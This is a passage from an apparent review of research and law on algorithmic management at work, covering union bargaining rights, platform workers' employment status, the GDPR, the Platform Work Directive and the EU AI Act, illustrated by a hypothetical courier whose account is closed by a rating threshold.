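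| Hungary | General labour and data protection law | No law or collective agreement specifically on AI at work |

Spain's March 2021 agreement for the banking sector is among the most specific. Staff have the right not to be subject to decisions that an algorithm makes alone, and can request mediation if they disagree with a decision. If automated decisions affect how a bank manages staff, the bank must tell worker representatives what data the system uses, how it works and how the results are evaluated. Another financial-sector agreement included similar rights later that year.

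Germany gave works councils the right to call in an expert on AI in 2021, but a dispute that year showed that such rights depend heavily on enforcement. The delivery company Lieferando used an app that sent each courier's exact location every 15 to 20 seconds and stored data that the company could link to individual employees. The data protection officer of the state of Baden-Württemberg raised concerns. Lieferando replied that it complied with the law, needed the data to run its service and did not use them for unauthorised performance checks. Molina and colleagues leave open how unions and works councils could intervene in such a case, and whether they need more rights to do so.

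They also found that in all four countries, outside suppliers often write the software. This is a problem because worker representatives negotiate with the employer, who may know little about how the system works. Even if the representatives see the parameters, they need technical skills to judge how these will affect workers. The German right to an expert helps with that judgement, but it does not give a works council any power over the supplier.

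Written rules are good evidence of what workers can demand, but not of how often bank clerks have challenged automated decisions or whether they succeeded. The contrast with Hungary is also hard to interpret. Hungarian unions are weak, but Hungarian firms also use less digital technology, and the government avoids regulation that might deter foreign investors. Any of these could explain why Hungary has no specific rules.

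Krzywdzinski, Gerst and Butollo (2023), in *Promoting human-centred AI in the workplace*, focused on German unions. They asked which uses of AI matter to unions and works councils, and what part union demands play in the political debate on regulation. They described AI at work as an early-stage technology with which unions had little experience. Gerst works for the metalworkers' union IG Metall, so the article benefits from inside knowledge but is also partly a union's account of its own strategy. Molina and colleagues report that IG Metall wanted EU legislation on AI to provide for test centres and qualified staff to evaluate AI systems. This would help works councils that cannot judge a system themselves.

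Ilsøe's 2017 article on services in Denmark, Sweden and Germany predates most of these rules. When it appeared, German works councils did not yet have their specific right to an expert on AI, and Danish couriers had no sectoral agreement. The aerospace study by Garneau, Pérez-Lauzon and Lévesque extends the comparison to Canada, where there are no works councils and unions bargain mostly with single employers. Any influence a Canadian plant union has over new technology must therefore come from something other than the institutions that explain the German and Danish results.

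### How far bargaining rights reach

The studies of established firms support the view that formal bargaining rights and broad agreements give workers influence over software. Norway is the best place to test this view, because the journal has published studies of both a call centre and a delivery platform there. Representatives in the call centre protected workers' privacy and discretion. The couriers won an agreement and a change to the scoring system, but their position later weakened. Both groups worked in a country with strong unions and close cooperation between unions and employers, so these traditions cannot explain why their results differed.

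Employment status probably explains much of the difference. Foodora could use self-employed couriers instead of employees, and it competed with a company that had no employed couriers. Couriers are also easier to replace than experienced call-centre agents, which would weaken their bargaining position even if they all had employment contracts. But the call-centre result may be less secure than it looks, because a telecommunications company can often move calls to a subcontractor that has no agreement.

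A sectoral agreement can also cover only part of its sector in practice. Denmark's agreement for food delivery, which the union 3F negotiated with Just Eat's employer association, has rules on digital devices and courier tracking. When Molina and colleagues wrote, only one company had joined it, and it applied to only some of that company's couriers. The Danish agreement for financial technology firms hardly mentions algorithmic management, although AI is fairly common in the sector.

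Molina and colleagues describe unions as weak in both Spain and Hungary, but only Spain has binding rules on algorithms at work. Spanish sector agreements cover many workers despite the unions' weakness, and the government has passed a law that gives worker representatives information about algorithms. Workers can therefore gain formal rights without strong unions if the state supports them, but it is less clear whether they can use those rights. The 2023 editors argue that individual rights work poorly without collective voice, which suggests that many workers cannot.

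The Hungarian evidence fits the general view better. Unions there lack money, staff and expertise, and hold only one of the eight to 24 seats on each sectoral training council. Attempts to organise delivery couriers have not led to an agreement. The lack of bargaining does not seem to come from a lack of interest, because Hungarian platform workers told researchers that their needs from a collective organisation included help with organising and pressure on platforms to improve working conditions and the algorithm. Weak bargaining in Hungary is also consistent with the regional contrast in the AIM-WORK survey.

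Platform workers' bargaining rights seem to last only if their platform's competitors face similar obligations. Fellesforbundet has since sued Wolt over the employment status of its couriers. Jesnes takes this as a sign that the union may prefer to challenge self-employment in court rather than negotiate an agreement for self-employed couriers.

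## Legal arguments about platforms, algorithms and AI at work

Fellesforbundet's lawsuit against Wolt depends on whether platform workers are employees, which lawyers have debated in the journal since 2017. They argue from premises about the law and the work to conclusions about what the law requires or should require. Readers can test these arguments by checking the premises and, for older articles, by looking at what courts and legislators did next.

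*En cumplimiento de la primera Ley de la robótica* (Todolí Signes, 2019) describes the simplest kind of automated management, in which a company sets a condition and the software applies the consequence. It illustrates this with a threshold of 4.6 out of 5 for a worker's average customer rating. If a delivery app closed every account below that threshold, a hypothetical meal courier in an EU city, whose contract calls her self-employed, could be locked out overnight because two weeks of slow restaurants had lowered her average to 4.5, without anyone at the company looking at her case.

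### Employee, self-employed or something else

The main example in Todolí-Signes's *The ‘gig economy’* (2017) is Uber. Uber set the fares, banned tips and kept 10 to 20 per cent of the price, while drivers chose their hours and paid for the car and fuel. Its manual suggested professional clothes, and jazz if the radio was on. A driver could ignore these suggestions, but customers might then give bad ratings, and Uber could deactivate drivers for those. The argument, which draws heavily on earlier legal scholarship, runs roughly as follows:

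1. Labour law exists to protect people who work for a living inside an organisation that someone else runs.
2. Platforms control the work even when they give no orders, because customers monitor it and the platform removes workers with poor ratings.
3. The workers contribute only their labour. They cannot build up their own clients, and a car or bicycle is a small investment beside the platform's technology.
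4. Labour law should therefore cover them, whatever the contract calls them.
5. But many employment rules do not fit people who choose when and how long they work.
6. Legislators should therefore write a special employment regulation for them.

The second premise is the most original part. A traditional firm limits how much it watches its staff because supervisors cost money, whereas customers watch all the time and are not paid for it.

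The fifth is weaker. Foodora's part-time contracts in Norway show that a delivery platform can operate under ordinary employment law, at least until a competitor with self-employed couriers enters the market. Todolí-Signes also preferred legislation because a court ruling would make companies liable for past violations. This gives companies a good reason to want a new statute, but it is less clear why workers should give up what they were owed under the old law.

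Spain and Italy already have special regimes for groups such as domestic workers, sportspeople and lawyers. The proposed regime for platform workers would let them choose their hours, up to a weekly maximum across all platforms, and would ban exclusive contracts. Platforms would refund running costs such as fuel, but not the cost of the phone or vehicle. The regime would also favour platforms by making workers liable for damage they cause, including to the platform's reputation, and by letting collective agreements set pay for waiting time below the minimum wage, or no pay at all.

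The main objection to a special status is that it may lower protection for people who are in fact employees. Suppose the minimum wage is €12 and Marta is logged in for 40 hours a week, 25 of them spent on deliveries. If all her hours count as work, she must earn at least €480. If an agreement removes waiting pay, the guarantee falls to €300, or €7.50 for each hour logged in. The proposal's scope makes this worse, because it would cover platforms that give no direct instructions and leave the others under ordinary law. A platform that controls its workers through ratings would then get the cheaper status, even though the second premise was that ratings control workers at least as well as instructions do.

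In its defence, most platform workers in 2017 had no employment protection, and €300 is better than no minimum. A third category does not end disputes about status, though. Britain already has one, the "worker", who has some employment rights but fewer than an employee. A tribunal classed Uber's drivers as workers, but Deliveroo's riders did not qualify because they could let someone else use their account, as Collins and Atkinson (2023) explain in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*. The riders' union therefore could not use the statutory procedure to make Deliveroo bargain, and the Supreme Court dismissed its appeal in November 2023.

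The Deliveroo case is also relevant to collective protection for crowdworkers, the subject of the 2017 article by Donini and colleagues. If the right to bargain depends on employment status, a platform can block bargaining for years by disputing that status. This is a reason to give collective rights to people who depend on a platform, without waiting for a court to classify them. The argument is strongest for online crowdworkers, because their status is often even harder to establish than a courier's.

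Fabo, Karanovic and Dukova (2017), in *In search of an adequate European policy response to the platform economy*, argued that platforms can create jobs and help discouraged and disadvantaged people into work, but that working conditions on them resembled 19th-century laissez-faire. They concluded that a regulatory framework was urgently needed. Their premises support regulating platforms rather than banning them or leaving them alone, but do not settle whether the rules should deal with employment status, pay or bargaining.

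### What the Platform Work Directive changed

EU governments adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), a Thoughts of European blog post on the delays that followed. Where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the Directive presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. The EU thus accepted steps 1 to 4 of the argument above but not steps 5 and 6, since the presumption leads to ordinary employment.

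Shifting the burden of proof matters because much of the evidence of control is in the platform's software, where a courier cannot see it. The presumption will not make every platform worker an employee. The European Commission estimates that platforms misclassify about one in five of them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, an article by two Human Rights Watch staff (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

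Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the Directive. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their labour laws.

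States that are late in putting a directive into national law risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice, which ordered Germany to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Fines do little for couriers in the meantime, because a directive binds states, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it becomes part of national law. Courts can still find that couriers are employees under existing law, as Spain's Supreme Court did for Glovo in 2020.

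### Data rights, health and bargaining

The GDPR, the EU data protection law that lets workers see their files, covers Marta whatever her contract says. With some exceptions, it also forbids leaving decisions with serious effects to software alone. In *Algorithms, artificial intelligence and automated decisions concerning workers*, Todolí-Signes (2019) argued that these protections are inadequate at work. Employers can now profile staff cheaply and let software recruit, promote or dismiss them. Workers do not know the reasons for a decision and so cannot defend themselves against discrimination. Todolí-Signes concluded that workers' representatives should help set the safeguards.

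A 2020 ruling in Bologna, for example, concerned Deliveroo's system, which reduced access to shifts for riders who had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A rider who saw only their own shifts could hardly have shown that the system penalised strikers.

Uber's treatment of its drivers is closer to Marta's case. Its software suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed them permanently if the low ratings continued. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for this and for telling drivers too little about it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. The company said it had dropped the policies years ago and that people now review such decisions, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions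 of accounts* (2026).

If the fine survives the appeal, it is evidence that individual data rights are stronger than Todolí-Signes suggested in 2019. But 171 French drivers had to complain together through a human rights organisation, and the authority announced the fine in August 2026, about four years after the last incidents. The fine alone also does not repay drivers' lost income. The case therefore still supports a role for collective bodies, especially before a system comes into use.

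Health and safety law does apply beforehand, and Todolí-Signes's 2021 article in the journal treats algorithmic management as an occupational health risk. Collins and Atkinson cite it for the finding that constant monitoring can cause stress, anxiety and burn-out. In the Spanish article, Todolí Signes argues that because a human supervisor must have training in risk prevention, software that replaces the supervisor should meet an equivalent condition. Its programmers must build the firm's risk assessment into its decisions. If they do not, the law should ban the firm from using the software to direct workers.

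The Spanish article also explains why learning systems may be worse for workers than fixed rules. A traditional productivity target is the same for everyone, but a learning system could find the most each worker can do by trial and error, and then set that as the target. Even simple software can pressure workers. Labour inspectors in Valencia recorded in 2017 that Deliveroo automatically messaged riders who stopped moving and told them to get going.

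The argument needs no new theory of privacy or fairness, because employers already have a duty to prevent harm. Its weakness is that it is hard to know which settings do harm. The survey evidence links algorithmic management to stress, but the links differ between its forms, and they don't show whether a threshold of 4.6 is less healthy than one of 4.3. The Platform Work Directive adopts part of the idea. Platforms must assess the risks that automated systems pose to workers' health and may not use these systems to put undue pressure on workers, but these rules protect only those with employee status.

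De Stefano and Taes (2023) consider collective bargaining the most suitable way to regulate these systems, which they see as a threat to privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of association. Collins and Atkinson agree for a practical reason: a statute sets one standard for the whole labour market and cannot keep pace with the software, while an agreement can fit one firm. They also argue that unions need not understand a model to bargain over it, since they can negotiate over what data the employer collects and what it may use them for. The GMB union, for example, got the delivery company Hermes to reprogram its payment system so that drivers receive at least the minimum wage, and to let workers challenge decisions made by technology.

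All this assumes that workers have someone to bargain for them, as they did in the German and Norwegian call centres. Most workers in Britain do not. When Collins and Atkinson wrote, 23 per cent of people in work belonged to a union and collective agreements covered 26 per cent. A union that won recognition through the statutory procedure could insist on negotiating over pay, hours and holidays, but the employer did not have to reach an agreement. Pay included an algorithm that set the fee for each delivery, but the union could not insist on negotiating over one that allocated work or disciplined people. Employers with at least 50 staff could also be required to consult them about major changes, but did not have to act on their views.

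Todolí-Signes has since proposed a stronger duty. *Specific risks of AI and potential effective regulation*, a summary from the Open University of Catalonia, describes an obligation to negotiate and agree with workers' representatives, and recurring audits of algorithms. This would give representatives real power over the software, but it would need a way to settle deadlocks, because a duty to agree lets either side block a change.

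### The AI Act and the case for lighter rules

Hassel and Özkiziltan (2023) argue for matching the response to the type of risk. A courier whose account is wrongly closed because of a score needs an explanation and a way to appeal. If delivery robots replace couriers, an appeal is useless, but retraining or income support would help. The AI Act is built around risk, but it deals with faulty or abusive systems and offers little to people whose jobs disappear.

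According to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*, the EU AI Act's high-risk category includes software for recruitment, promotion, termination, task allocation and performance monitoring. Such systems must meet standards of accuracy and governance and allow human oversight. Collins and Atkinson criticised the draft for letting developers assess their own systems and for giving workers no rights. They also feared that it would stop countries from going further.

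The final Act addresses some of this. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. Member states may keep or adopt rules that are better for workers. The Act also bans software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Özkiziltan and Landini (2025) asked whether the Act protects workers. The final text protects them mainly as a product-safety law would, since workers are told about a system but have no say in whether the employer buys it.

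An amendment to the EU AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also relaxed the duty to train staff in using AI, so that companies must take supporting measures but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before the new date fall under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. The original Act had a similar exemption, which the delay extends to systems that enter the market during the additional sixteen months.

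The European Parliament passed the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Legislators had two main reasons. They wanted technical standards and support to be in place before enforcement begins, which Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives as the official aim. They also thought Europe needed to support start-ups and make AI easier to build, according to a legislator in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The British government made a similar case for lighter data protection rules in 2022, speaking of "reducing the burdens on business".

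The point about standards is fair, because a small firm can hardly prove compliance with a standard that nobody has written. But it justifies a delay much better than a lasting exemption for systems sold in the meantime. The growth argument is harder to apply to management software, since the employer gets the savings while a wrong score harms the worker. The usual case for light rules on platforms is flexibility, and Todolí-Signes accepted in 2017 that a guaranteed wage can be costly when workers choose their own hours. Todolí-Signes also warned in the same article that platforms may undercut other firms simply because they do not apply employment standards, in which case their low prices are poor evidence of efficiency.

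### What Marta could claim

The proposals and laws would help Marta in very different ways, and some only if they had applied before her rating fell.

| Proposal or law | What it would give Marta | What she would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Special employment status (Todolí-Signes, 2017) | Ordinary dismissal law, which would apply wherever the special rules are silent | Guaranteed pay for waiting time |
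| European framework (Fabo and colleagues, 2017) | Minimum standards for platform work | A specific remedy for a closed account |
| Collective protection (the subject of Donini and colleagues, 2017) | A union that could act for her even if she is self-employed | An individual right to return |
| Collective data governance (Todolí-Signes, 2019) | Representatives with a say in the 4.6 rule before it took effect | A quick remedy of her own |
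| Health protection by design (Todolí-Signes, 2021) | A score that allows for illness or dangerous weather | Protection from an unfair but harmless rule |
| Bargaining (De Stefano and Taes, 2023) | A warning and a hearing, if the agreement includes them | Any help where no union represents couriers |
| The Directive's rights for all workers, adopted in Britain (Collins and Atkinson, 2023) | The same rights if she worked in Britain, or in a warehouse | A government willing to adopt them, when they wrote |
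| GDPR | Access to her data and grounds for a complaint | A fast decision |
| Platform Work Directive | A presumption of employment, a human decision on closure, and a review | National law to enforce this in most states |
| AI Act | Possibly an explanation, from December 2027 | Any right to keep working |

The Platform Work Directive is the law that best fits her case. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains that only a human may suspend or dismiss a platform worker, and that workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them. These rights apply whether or not she is an employee. The Directive also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state. This ban would matter if the score used her tone of voice, but it does not affect a score made up of customer ratings.

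The AI Act may not apply to Marta's case. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and "close the account below 4.6" is such a rule. A platform could therefore face fewer duties under the Act for using a crude threshold than for using a trained model that takes late restaurants and bad weather into account. The GDPR and the Directive avoid this problem because they cover both kinds of automated decision.

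In Italy or Estonia, Marta could now rely on national law that implements the Directive. In Germany she would have to use the GDPR and existing employment law. Where the right to a human decision exists, its value depends on the reviewer. An employee who approves fifty closures an hour meets the wording of the law but is unlikely to notice that the restaurants were slow.

If a subcontractor employed her, she would already be an employee, so the presumption would add little, but the platform's app could still decide whether she worked. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support such a ban on subcontracted labour.
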